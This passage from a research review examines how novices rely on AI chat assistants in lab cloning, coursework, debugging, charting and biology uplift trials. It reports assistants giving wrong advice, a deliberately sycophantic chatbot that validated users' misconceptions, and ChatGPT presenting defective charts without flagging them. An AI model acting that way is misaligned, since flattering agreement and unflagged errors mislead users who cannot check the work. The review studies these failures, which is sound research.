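If these coders agreed on 84% of episodes, kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Finally, the researchers compare the codes with the outcomes, for example by asking whether people who followed wrong advice failed more often than people who ignored it. This shows only a correlation, because wrong advice isn't randomly assigned, and a hard question is likely to lead both the assistant and the person to a wrong answer.

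A language model can code the transcripts much faster than people can, which is a big advantage in a study as long as the Active Site trial. The main risk is that the model may have the same knowledge gaps as the assistant it is grading. If it doesn't detect an error, it will mark the answer right, and the study will miss the same errors the novices missed.

Even random coding errors distort the results, because wrong advice is usually rarer than right advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of advice is wrong and the coding model mislabels 15% of both right and wrong advice. It will label 22% of all advice as wrong, but about three fifths of that advice will actually be right. If people follow 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the coded data will show them following 69% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice. They will seem much worse at telling good advice from bad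 than they are.

### The right materials, plus several wrong ones

Rodriguez and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, studied the Active Site transcripts to find out why the assistants had helped so little. They began with how participants chose the pieces of DNA to join and a method for joining them, a part of the cloning task that can be done entirely on a computer. They expected assistants to do this well if given enough context. A wrong choice also guaranteed failure later, and the choice was easy to check in the participants' notebooks.

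The trial's original coding of this step counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces of DNA, even alongside wrong ones, so someone who requested everything on the list would have passed. Of the 77 people with assistants, 60 requested materials and 56 of those passed, though many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so the coding made it seem that hardly anyone had trouble with this step and that nearly all the failures happened at the bench.

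Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

| People with assistants | Original coding | Recoding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

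Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and the other 17 had a workable plan. In the original coding, only four had chosen wrongly.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate of how well these novices could do the manual work, because nobody knows whether the people with unworkable plans would have made mistakes by hand too. The people who chose correctly were probably more skilled or more careful than the rest. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 26% to 59%. Counting only the last attempt may hide some manual failures, since a person could have started with the right plan, made a mistake at the bench, and then switched to a wrong plan because the right one seemed to have failed.

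Still, the bad plans may have greatly reduced the number of people who completed the task. If the 31 people with unworkable plans had used workable ones and succeeded 41% of the time, about 13 more would have completed the task, for a total of 25 of 77, or 32%, compared with 18.4% in the internet group. If all 31 would have failed at the bench even with workable plans, the total would have stayed at 12.

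In the transcripts, the assistants often gave incorrect advice. The mid-2025 models also did much worse than 2026 models on poorly written prompts, and made several consequential mistakes that the 2026 models don't. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but weaker evidence of how much better novices would do, because a new model's answer to an old question doesn't show what the participant would have asked or done next.

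Findings about model errors seem to go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. They classed 44% as expired, meaning at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. The expired findings include the tendency to invent citations, but errors on specialised subjects have only weakened. An error rate from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. Better models may not much change how readily novices accept the errors that remain.

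### Three explanations for the weak laboratory result

The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, asked for help badly, or received advice they could not recognise as wrong. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low success rates to hard tasks, a short schedule and participants' lack of laboratory experience. These factors can explain why few people in either group succeeded, but not by themselves why the group with assistants did no better, since both groups faced them.

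Seventeen of the 29 people with workable plans failed at the bench, as expected if tacit knowledge was the barrier, so manual skill probably mattered. But a lack of skill can't fully explain the cloning failures, because 31 people used a plan that no amount of skill could have rescued. The recoding checked only the choice of materials and method, so some of the 17 may have failed because an assistant gave them bad instructions for carrying out a good plan.

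Poor elicitation is harder to separate from wrong advice. The same vague prompt can lead one model to a wrong answer and another to the right one, and it seems odd to blame the novice only when the model gets it wrong. Older models coped badly with poor prompts, which suggests that both causes were at work together. One useful test would be to rewrite a failed prompt with all the relevant information and give it to the same model, to see whether clearer prompting would have helped the novice.

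Novices may have struggled with cloning because they didn't recognise wrong advice, which the assistants often gave. About half of the people who requested materials were still using an unworkable plan at the end, though they had weeks to notice the problem. When an experiment fails, a novice can't tell from the failure alone what went wrong, and a manual error is an obvious possibility. This explanation also fits the better results in cell culture, where the assistants' instructions were usable.

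However, researchers can attribute a wrong choice in a notebook to over-reliance only if they find the same choice in the assistant's earlier advice. Otherwise, the person may have misread a correct answer or followed a website. The counts in the table also cover only people with assistants. People in the internet group had to make the same choices, and if they chose badly just as often, the assistants may have failed to help without causing additional errors.

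SecureBio had already taken a position on tacit knowledge. Nine days before the reanalysis came out, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on novices' lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse. Mak is an author of both posts. This is a reason to look carefully at judgement calls such as using only the last attempt, but not to doubt the counts, which come from notebooks.

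Bad plans seem to have been a major obstacle in cloning, and wrong advice probably produced many of them. The transcripts don't show how much each of the three causes contributed, because one person can ask a poor question, believe the wrong answer and also lack manual skill. An experiment could separate the causes better by giving some novices a plan that experts had checked. If most of them still failed, lack of manual skill would be the main barrier.

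### Students who had good advice and still failed

Wrong advice was much less common in a study of university students. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students used GPT-4 to help with quiz questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The conversations took place in autumn 2023, in course sessions where the assistant replaced the students' usual peers for 30 minutes.

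Each conversation got four yes-or-no labels: whether the assistant's answer was correct, whether it was relevant to the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct. This coding works even for students who had no answer of their own before seeing the assistant's.

| Assistant's answer | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
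|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but not relevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Incorrect | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

In 20.9% of conversations, students followed correct, relevant advice and still got the question wrong. In another 14.6%, they ignored such advice and got the question wrong. They followed incorrect advice and got the question wrong in only 4.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not generally over-rely on the assistant.

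That conclusion seems too generous. Students rarely followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer partly because they rarely received incorrect advice. When they did, they followed it in 30 of 56 conversations (54%), compared with 131 of 212 (62%) for correct, relevant advice. The ratio used by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, is only 1.15 here. Chance could easily produce a difference this small between the two rates.

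The labels may also make the students' judgement look worse than it was. Of the students who followed incorrect advice, 57% got the question right, compared with 50% of those who followed correct, relevant advice. This is probably because one mistake or contradiction anywhere in a conversation was enough to make the whole conversation "incorrect". In one example, the assistant gave both −617.00 and −618.67 as the answer to the same calculation. The second is right, so a student who used it would count as having followed incorrect advice and succeeded.

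GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, supplied the first three labels, while teaching assistants graded the final answers. Human experts had labelled 30 conversations. The researchers gave GPT-4o three to five of these as examples and tested it on the rest, where it agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time. But with only about 26 test conversations, a result of 85% could reflect a true agreement rate from roughly 65% to 95%. Labelling errors at that rate could easily make students who judged advice fairly well look as if they hardly judged it at all.

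It is also hard to distinguish failing to apply advice from ignoring it. In the paper's example of failed application, a student asks for the formula relating heat to entropy and gets the right one, but then divides by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they left the temperature in Celsius. This category is for students who followed the advice, yet according to the paper's explanation of the example, this student did not.

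Combining the two categories avoids that problem. The student still got the question wrong in 112 (53%) of the 212 conversations with correct, relevant advice. The entropy example shows how this can happen without over-reliance, since the correct formula is not enough for someone who doesn't know which units it needs.

The transcripts also show poor elicitation. In 47 conversations, the assistant's answer was correct but did not address the student's question, often because the student had left out information. One student asked whether L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding limits, could solve "this" without saying what "this" was. Students answered incorrectly in 40 of these conversations. The students had little experience with ChatGPT in 2023, and nearly half used it for only one question, so students today may ask better questions.

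Comparison with the Active Site trial suggests the most common kind of failure depends heavily on the task. On quiz questions that GPT-4 usually answered correctly, students lost most of their potential gain by misusing or ignoring good advice. In cloning, following the advice was riskier because it was often wrong.

### Asking for help and using the answer

*RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded how students asked a chat assistant for help separately from how they used its answers. A student can ask a lazy question and then think hard about the answer, or ask a precise question and paste in whatever comes back. The study followed 79 students in a web programming course who spent 20 minutes building a to-do list application with the assistant.

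The researchers divided the work into 427 segments, each made up of consecutive messages about one programming concept and the accompanying code edits. They labelled both how students sought help and how they used the response as passive, active or constructive. Copying the task instructions into the chat is passive help-seeking, asking about a specific error is active, and asking for a hint instead of the full code is constructive. Pasting the response unchanged is passive use, adjusting it is active, and writing new code based on it is constructive.

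Students were passive in both chatting and coding in 44% of segments, but the two labels differed in 46%. One student repeatedly pasted the instructions into the chat but wrote the code independently. Researchers would probably have called this student highly reliant based on the chat messages alone, but independent based on the code edits alone.

Students who asked more actively also tended to use the answers more actively, but the association was weak (0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1). Jin and colleagues suggest that specific questions lead to smaller answers, which are easier to think about and fit into existing code. Of the 91 students in the course who took part, 17 said they had trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it.

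RelianceScope doesn't record whether the assistant's advice was right, so it can't measure over-reliance. Under its rules, coders also choose the more engaged label when a segment shows signs of both more and less engagement, which will tend to make students look less passive than they were.

Deciding how someone used a response requires interpreting their edits as well as the conversation, and neither human coders nor language models did this very reliably. Even after several rounds of resolving disagreements, the coders agreed 83.6% of the time on help-seeking and 71.6% of the time on use of the response. These rates don't correct for chance. Language models labelled at most 72% of segments correctly for help-seeking and 63% for use of the response.

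The researchers also excluded 11 logs, about one in eight, because the students had copied code from somewhere else, presumably a general-purpose chatbot. These students could have looked unusually independent from their messages alone, because they got help outside the recorded conversation. A transcript can also make people look more reliant than they are, since it doesn't show whether they checked every answer in a textbook.

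### What people did when they missed planted errors

Grading natural conversations is hard partly because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, avoided this problem by planting errors in the assistant's answers. They asked 77 people, mostly students, to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The assistant, based on GPT-4, gave plausible false information and had instructions to defend it when people objected.

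For the article and trip tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the person's final work, out of 11 for the article and 20 for the trip. For the survival task, people ranked the items in one scenario with the assistant and in the other without it, and the score was based on how much worse they did with it.

Browser software recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut these logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to group similar windows, and looked for groups that came mainly from people with high or low scores. They then interpreted typical examples by hand, with help from what people had written about their strategies. They found five patterns:

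- In trip planning, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- People with low over-reliance often read the task carefully at the start of the article and trip tasks. Some described having a rough outline in mind before they used the assistant's answer.
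- In the survival task, people with high over-reliance went back to the assistant for each ranking decision. People with low over-reliance read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- When summarising, people with high over-reliance moved quickly to the obvious parts of the page and copied or pasted large blocks. People with low over-reliance made small changes to particular sentences.
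- Some people with high over-reliance paused, questioned the assistant about its ranking, and then accepted its answer.

The last pattern is the most interesting for novices on complex tasks, although the researchers saw it in only nine people. These people noticed a possible error but checked it with the assistant that had made it. One asked whether there was any air on the moon, a good reason to doubt that matches would be useful there. Another disagreed with the assistant, discussed the reasons with it, and came away convinced. A novice in a laboratory could easily do the same after a failed experiment. However, the study's assistant was designed to stick to its answers more than usual, and an ordinary assistant might have admitted its mistake.

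The evidence on copying is weaker than it looks because the trip score counts the planted errors in the final plan without adjusting for the plan's length. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs keeps more text, and therefore more errors. The score partly measures how much people copied, so copying is not an independent sign of poor judgement.

The conditions also encouraged reliance. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers set the difficulty so that they would need the assistant. The researchers also warned them that their pay might fall if they didn't use it or take the work seriously. Rapid copying may have been a sensible response to the deadline. The researchers also gave every window from a person's task the score for the whole task, so a minute of careful checking would count as an over-reliant person's behaviour if that person later missed many errors. Liu and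 colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict over-reliance from these behaviours.

A bigger problem is that the logs don't show what people were thinking. Liu and colleagues interpret a long pause followed by a question as doubt, but the person may have been tired, reading, or looking at their phone. Participants wrote about their thinking only after each task, and their accounts were sometimes vague. In pilot tests, the researchers had asked people to think aloud as they worked. Unsupervised people stopped talking, and supervised people found the task more mentally demanding, so the main study relied on the logs and written accounts.

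## Think-aloud studies: why novices accept or question an answer

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work. Researchers record the speech along with the screen, so they have to guess less about what pauses and clicks mean. Psychologists have long argued over whether the method changes the thinking it records. That matters here because a badly worded instruction can make participants more careful, and researchers are trying to find out how careful people are.

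### Saying a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can directly report only the handful of items they are attending to at a given moment. They can simply say thoughts that are already in words. Finding words for an image may slow them down slightly but shouldn't change what they think next. But people often act without attending to a reason, so to answer "Why did you do that?" they must work out something that wasn't part of their original thinking.

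Timing also matters, because a report given afterwards depends on memory. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" is especially risky, since people may answer with a theory of how the tasks should be done. Ericsson and Simon also distrusted leading questions. A person can say yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering whether they did, but someone who mentions X unprompted while working was probably thinking about it. By the same logic, a novice who mutters "that number looks wrong" gives better evidence of doubt than one who later agrees that they had some.

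Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommended practising on a simple task first, such as multiplying 24 by 36 mentally. People thinking aloud properly produce fragments like "carry the 2" and rarely correct themselves. People talking to a listener instead form full sentences, fill in missing steps and tend to choose more orderly methods that are easier to describe. This often changes their performance, mostly for the better.

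In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, Fox, Ericsson and Best tested whether thinking aloud changes performance. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, performance did not change when people only voiced their current thoughts, but improved when researchers also asked for explanations or other extra information. Ericsson was testing his own theory, though the number of studies makes the result hard to dismiss. An average can hide differences between tasks, and the same source mentions some evidence that even plain thinking aloud affects performance on certain tasks.

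Asking people to explain why they accept an answer is a problem for research on over-reliance, because it may prompt them to check the answer for the first time. Researchers often mix requests for explanation with instructions to simply think aloud. *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving* used fairly pure think-aloud instructions. It had participants practise on multiplication problems and told them to say whatever they were naturally thinking, without extra thinking or filtering. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of an AI fact-checker, asked five people to talk through their decisions and warned them that the researcher might ask why they had done something. This is a reasonable way to learn what confuses people, but it probably makes them look more careful than they would be alone.

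### Talking while typing to an assistant

A person who thinks aloud while using a chat assistant is both speaking and typing. The speech is supposed to be unedited thought, but the typed message is for a listener, so the person has to turn a vague worry into a request the assistant can act on. On Ericsson and Simon's account, writing that message could itself improve the person's thinking, much as explaining does. They note that many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to develop their ideas. A novice might therefore get some benefit from an assistant before it answers, although nobody in the studies below measured this.

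This effect doesn't distort a study, since people write prompts in ordinary use too, but the extra speech might. Reading a long answer, composing a reply and talking all compete for the same verbal attention, so people are likely to go quiet at the moments that matter most. Liu and colleagues dropped thinking aloud after their pilot tests for related reasons. The speech can also turn into conversation, as it did for students in *Designing Conversational AI to Support Think-Aloud Practice in Technical Interview Preparation* (2025), who felt that they were in a two-way conversation when they practised thinking aloud to an AI interviewer. This suited interview practice, but people talking to an interviewer are explaining, even if they have been told to think aloud.

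Recording what people say as they work is still useful because a prompt alone may not show what they were thinking. An expert might type "What is wrong with this code?" to save time, while a beginner might type it because they have no idea where to start.

### Leading the assistant and being led by it

One participant in *Who's the Leader?* typed that question while saying they were unsure how to begin. Bo and colleagues had given eight students an hour and a free version of ChatGPT to repair a program that predicts whether a person has a high income. The researchers had planted three faults: the model was too complex and fitted its training data too closely, the data had been split without shuffling, and there were too few high earners for the model to predict them well.

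The researchers coded each turn of the conversation by whether the participant or the assistant was directing the work. A participant who was *leading* asked specific, planned questions, such as which settings matter most for this type of model. A participant who was *led by* the assistant asked open questions and followed its suggestions. The researchers then coded whether the participant used the response and whether that was the right decision, as in the two-by-two table of reliance.

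The distinction has a short history in research on programming tools. Barke and colleagues had separated *acceleration*, in which programmers know the next step and use the tool to get there sooner, from *exploration*, in which they use it to find a possible next step. Prather and colleagues described beginners who *shepherd* a tool towards the code they want and others who *drift* from one suggestion to the next. Prather's group added eye-tracking in 2024 and, according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), found that stronger novices could ignore poor suggestions that could pull struggling students further off course. Eye-tracking is useful because people can't easily report where they look, but other evidence is needed to explain why they look there. As *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* points out, a run of glances could mean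 that a reader is summarising or comparing.

In *Who's the Leader?*, four of the five people with the best final programs had led in at least half of their turns. Over-reliance was more common when people followed the assistant, and under-reliance was more common when they led. Everyone solved or attempted at least one problem, and two people solved all three. But final scores ranged from 0 to 0.28, while the untouched program scored 0.16 and the best achievable score was about 0.32. Some participants handed back a worse program than they had started with, even though they had found a real fault.

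The evidence that novices should take the lead is weak. Scores on a five-question quiz taken before the task correlated at 0.93 with the final result. With eight people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.99, so the link is probably strong, though its exact size is uncertain. People who knew more could ask better questions and judge the answers better, and telling a beginner to ask specific questions wouldn't give them that knowledge.

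Leading prompts could also cause over-reliance. One participant asked for code to standardise the data, which means putting all the variables on a common scale. This type of model doesn't need it, but ChatGPT supplied the code without mentioning this, and the participant used it. When participants asked open questions, ChatGPT sometimes replied with more than ten possible fixes, and they couldn't tell which ones mattered. One person correctly set out to limit the model's complexity but then spent a long time trying values that ChatGPT suggested, none of which suited the data.

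### When the assistant agrees with the mistake

The request for standardisation code went wrong because the assistant did what the novice asked. Researchers call excessive agreement with a user *sycophancy*. To test its effects, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, built two chatbots, one that validated users' mistaken ideas and one that tended to correct them. Twenty-four undergraduates, most of whom had taken an introductory machine-learning course, completed two debugging tasks, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of chatbots with tasks. Each task had four planted faults and lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

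Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before each answer, another model with access to the solutions gave the chatbot a list of the user's likely misconceptions. The agreeable chatbot had instructions to support the user's beliefs. The other had no special instructions, but the list alone led it to correct people. The researchers acknowledge that this made it more corrective than an ordinary assistant, so the gap between the two chatbots is probably larger than it would be between two ordinary products.

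The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale from 0%, meaning no improvement, to 100%, meaning the best result the researchers themselves could get. People averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported test, runs from roughly 17 to 72 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

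To find out what had happened in between, two researchers divided each session into chunks of work, each with a single goal. They labelled every question, response and code change within a chunk, then classified the chunk as one of the four reliance outcomes or as a purely conceptual discussion. Their agreement on a sample of six sessions was 0.71 (Cohen's kappa).

Participants brought misconceptions to the two chatbots at similar rates and relied on them at similar rates, but they spent significantly more time over-relying on the agreeable one. This suggests that people were no more willing to follow the agreeable chatbot's advice, but that more of the advice they followed was bad.

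However, that result follows partly from the coding rules. A chunk counted as over-reliance when the user asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception and the user acted on it. A chatbot that rarely confirms mistakes will rarely produce such chunks, even if people follow its other errors. The statistical tests also appear to treat chunks from the same person as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The difference in final performance is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the coding rules or on how the tests treat chunks.

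To measure beliefs, the researchers asked participants to rate their confidence in 12 true-or-false statements about each task, from −100 to 100, before and after using the chatbot. The corrective chatbot moved people's confidence in the right direction, especially where they had started out wrong. The agreeable one had no measurable effect, so the harm was mostly that people's mistakes went uncorrected. Frequent chatbot users seemed much less affected. In the researchers' model, the estimated harm from agreement was about 22 points for lighter users and only 4 for frequent ones, but the study had only 24 participants and these estimates could easily change in a larger one.

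In the interviews, only seven of the 24 participants described a difference between the chatbots related to agreement. Five noticed something else, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed nothing. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they believed that their programs had improved more with the corrective chatbot and said it had given them more alternative ideas. Several sensed that the sessions went differently but blamed their own questions. One participant, who had spent much of a session trying to fix useless code, said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

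That remark came after the work, and participants thought aloud only while answering the quizzes and surveys, so the study has no record of what they were thinking as the chatbot agreed with them. The researchers also encouraged people to begin with their own hypotheses, because in pilot tests open questions revealed few misconceptions and the two chatbots behaved alike. This complicates the advice to take the lead, since a sycophantic assistant does the most damage to a novice who leads confidently in the wrong direction and may do little to one who just asks what is wrong.

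Correction doesn't always work either. One participant insisted that a model with only six input variables couldn't be fitting its training data too closely. The corrective chatbot correctly said that it was, but the participant ignored the chatbot and later rated it lower for reliability.

### When the chart is both the answer and the evidence

A novice debugging a program can at least run it and see whether the score changes. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which novices depend on the assistant even for that kind of check. They asked 20 people with no training in data analysis or design to make and interpret charts about films or cars with ChatGPT. The assistant drew the chart, often explained what it meant, and redrew it if the person complained. Someone who wanted to check the explanation would naturally look at the chart, which could also be wrong.

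The participants completed 60 sessions and produced 178 charts. Three researchers judged 22 of the charts unusable and another 20 hard to use. ChatGPT did not present any of these 42 as defective. In 12 cases it didn't mention the problem, and in the other 30 it offered an improvement as optional. Eight participants expressed scepticism about ChatGPT, but the researchers found only three attempts across the 60 sessions to check the underlying data or calculations.

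Participants gave most of their reasons for trusting the assistant in interviews, which are weaker evidence than remarks made during the work. Seven said they trusted it because it could follow instructions, and eight because its charts looked clear. But looking clear is a poor guide to whether a chart is right. One participant called a chart "clear and easy to understand" although the charts in that person's sessions averaged 2.4 design flaws. Many of the flaws were minor, such as missing units.

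Two participants asked about film budgets and earnings over time and got line charts with almost identical designs but opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one participant and added them up for the other. Either calculation could be correct, depending on the question. A novice who didn't know that ChatGPT had made a choice had no reason to ask about it.

People also struggled to fix the problems they did see. Of 16 attempts to make a cluttered chart readable, 11 failed. One participant said that a small adjustment they had asked for "completely wrecked the entire chart". Each request could redraw the whole chart, so fixing one fault could introduce others.

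Still, the participants wrote down only 11 factually wrong conclusions. They recorded three to five conclusions per session, so this is about 4% to 6% of the total. All 11 errors came from misreading ChatGPT's charts, not from its text, and ten of the 11 charts involved were cluttered, hard to use or poorly designed. Looking only for copied false statements would have missed all of these errors, even though the charts probably caused most of them.

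Lee and colleagues also sorted the sessions by how much initiative people took. In 23 *delegator* sessions, people left the design to ChatGPT and didn't question its output. In 37 *decision-maker* sessions, they specified a design or asked about the result. Decision-maker sessions didn't produce better charts. They averaged 1.59 design flaws per chart, compared with 1.33 in delegator sessions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the unusable charts came from decision-maker sessions.

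This may be partly because some novices asked for unworkable designs. But an unreadable chart could also have put a session in the decision-maker group, by giving the person a good reason to ask about it or demand a different one. People who got a decent chart at once could stop there, and 65% of delegator sessions ended after a single prompt.

The number of flaws depends on the product. When the researchers sent the 60 opening prompts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither produced an unusable chart, while ChatGPT had produced four. ChatGPT's charts averaged 2.47 flaws, compared with 0.72 for Gemini's and 1.05 for Claude's. But some of the remaining errors were harder to see. Claude sometimes left out data points without saying so, and it occasionally described patterns in a chart that had failed to appear.

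### From sixteen people to 308

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used a think-aloud study to identify what might sway people, then ran an experiment to test it. In the think-aloud study, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. Half had technical knowledge of language models, but none already knew the answers to their questions, so they were all novices for this task.

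ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in one case it gave no answer. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.97 when they accepted a right one.

The participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only eight.

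The recordings and interviews suggested three influences on whether people accepted an answer. People said that detailed explanations made an answer seem more reliable. They became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, for example by saying that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that both had hosted twice. They also looked for sources, and one participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board size wrong. People gave 11 correct answers despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, seven of them after checking sources.

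Kim and colleagues then tested explanations and sources on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with advice from a made-up assistant called Theta. The researchers randomly varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it linked to sources. Theta was right half the time, and participants did not learn during the experiment whether an answer was correct. In the last column of the table, 1 means that people agreed with right and wrong answers equally often.

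| What came with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong without help, so a wrong answer from Theta often matched what participants already believed. Some of this agreement therefore came from participants' existing mistakes rather than over-reliance.

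Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6, though the second increase, taken alone, could be due to chance. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. The think-aloud participants were right that explanations influenced them, but wrong to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer was reliable.

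The best kind of help depends on how often the assistant is right. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate assistant, explanations alone would lead to more correct final answers than sources alone once the assistant was right more than about 75% of the time. Giving both would lead to more correct final answers than either alone once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time.

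Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24.2% if links were available but they didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, which isn't always true of an assistant's sources.

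The evidence on contradictions is weaker. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people still agreed with these 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The researchers hadn't assigned contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. In the think-aloud study, participants who spotted a contradiction often pursued it, but there was no way to count the contradictions that participants read past without comment.

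### What eight or sixteen people can establish

Like the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, think-aloud studies can show that something happens but not how often. If a novice says they don't know where to start, asks the assistant an open question and follows its bad suggestion, this shows that being led can end in over-reliance, although the novice's lack of knowledge may have mattered more.

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants accepted nine of 13 wrong answers (69%), but even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 87%. The seven people in 24 who noticed sycophancy could reflect a true rate from about 15% to 49%. These ranges account only for chance, and not for the fact that a researcher was watching or that most participants were students or other well-educated volunteers.

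Small studies also miss uncommon behaviour. If a quarter of novices make a certain mistake, a study of eight people has a 90% chance of including at least one who makes it. If one in 20 makes it, the chance falls to 34%, or 71% with 24 people. A list of mechanisms from such a study will contain mostly the common ones, but a rare mistake could matter more than all of them if it ruins a long experiment.

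Studies have stayed small largely because coding speech takes training and time. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) proposes automatic coding, which could make samples of hundreds practical, though, as with chat logs, the model that does the coding may miss the same things the assistant misses. With larger samples, researchers could also test directly whether speaking changes reliance. They could give novices the same assistant with the same planted errors, and randomly assign them to work silently, think aloud or explain each decision. If the explainers caught many more errors than the silent group, studies that ask people for their reasons would be underestimating how often novices normally accept an answer.

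## Trials of screen-based work: large gains for novices, and the gap to the model alone

Trials of work done entirely on a screen provide the strongest evidence that chat assistants help novices. Several found large gains, including one in biology, where assistants had made little measurable difference in lab work. But novices with assistants have also done much worse than the same models working alone, and on some tasks they did no better than people without an assistant.

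### Hard biology questions

Zhang and colleagues gave difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. In one condition, participants had only the internet, with AI-written search summaries turned off. In the other, they could also use several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English literature, psychology and film, answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers assigned each of them to one condition for a longer coding or design problem.

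After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The gain is very large, but novices with LLMs were still wrong about five times in six.

The assistants also kept helping after people had got started. Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes, and on most tests the scores of people with LLMs continued to improve while the scores of people without them hardly changed. If the assistants had only sped up the early work, the unaided group should have started to catch up.

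Novices with LLMs beat trained experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the novices had at least 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the experts might have won with the same amount of time. The results may not apply to all novices, since ten people answered all the written questions and some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts.

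According to Scale AI, the largest gaps between the groups appeared on the longer, more complex tasks. On one such coding problem, people with LLMs averaged 77.8% and people without them 16.7%. But the longest task, which took up to 13 hours and had six parts in sequence, was the only one of the eight test sets on which LLMs didn't help. People with LLMs averaged 53.4% and people without them 58.2%. Only about 15 people attempted it, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

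Zhang and colleagues think LLMs made no difference on that task because everyone received the key research paper at the start, which left less for an assistant to find. This is plausible, but the task also had the most steps that depended on earlier ones, which could also explain the result. The study can't show which explanation is right.

### Understanding a program without its source code

Reverse engineers work out what a piece of software does from its compiled form, without the source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied 24 novices and 24 experts who each analysed two programs, one with LLM help and one without. The participants couldn't run the programs. They had to explain in writing how someone could access a protected file, and the researchers scored their explanations from 0 to 8.

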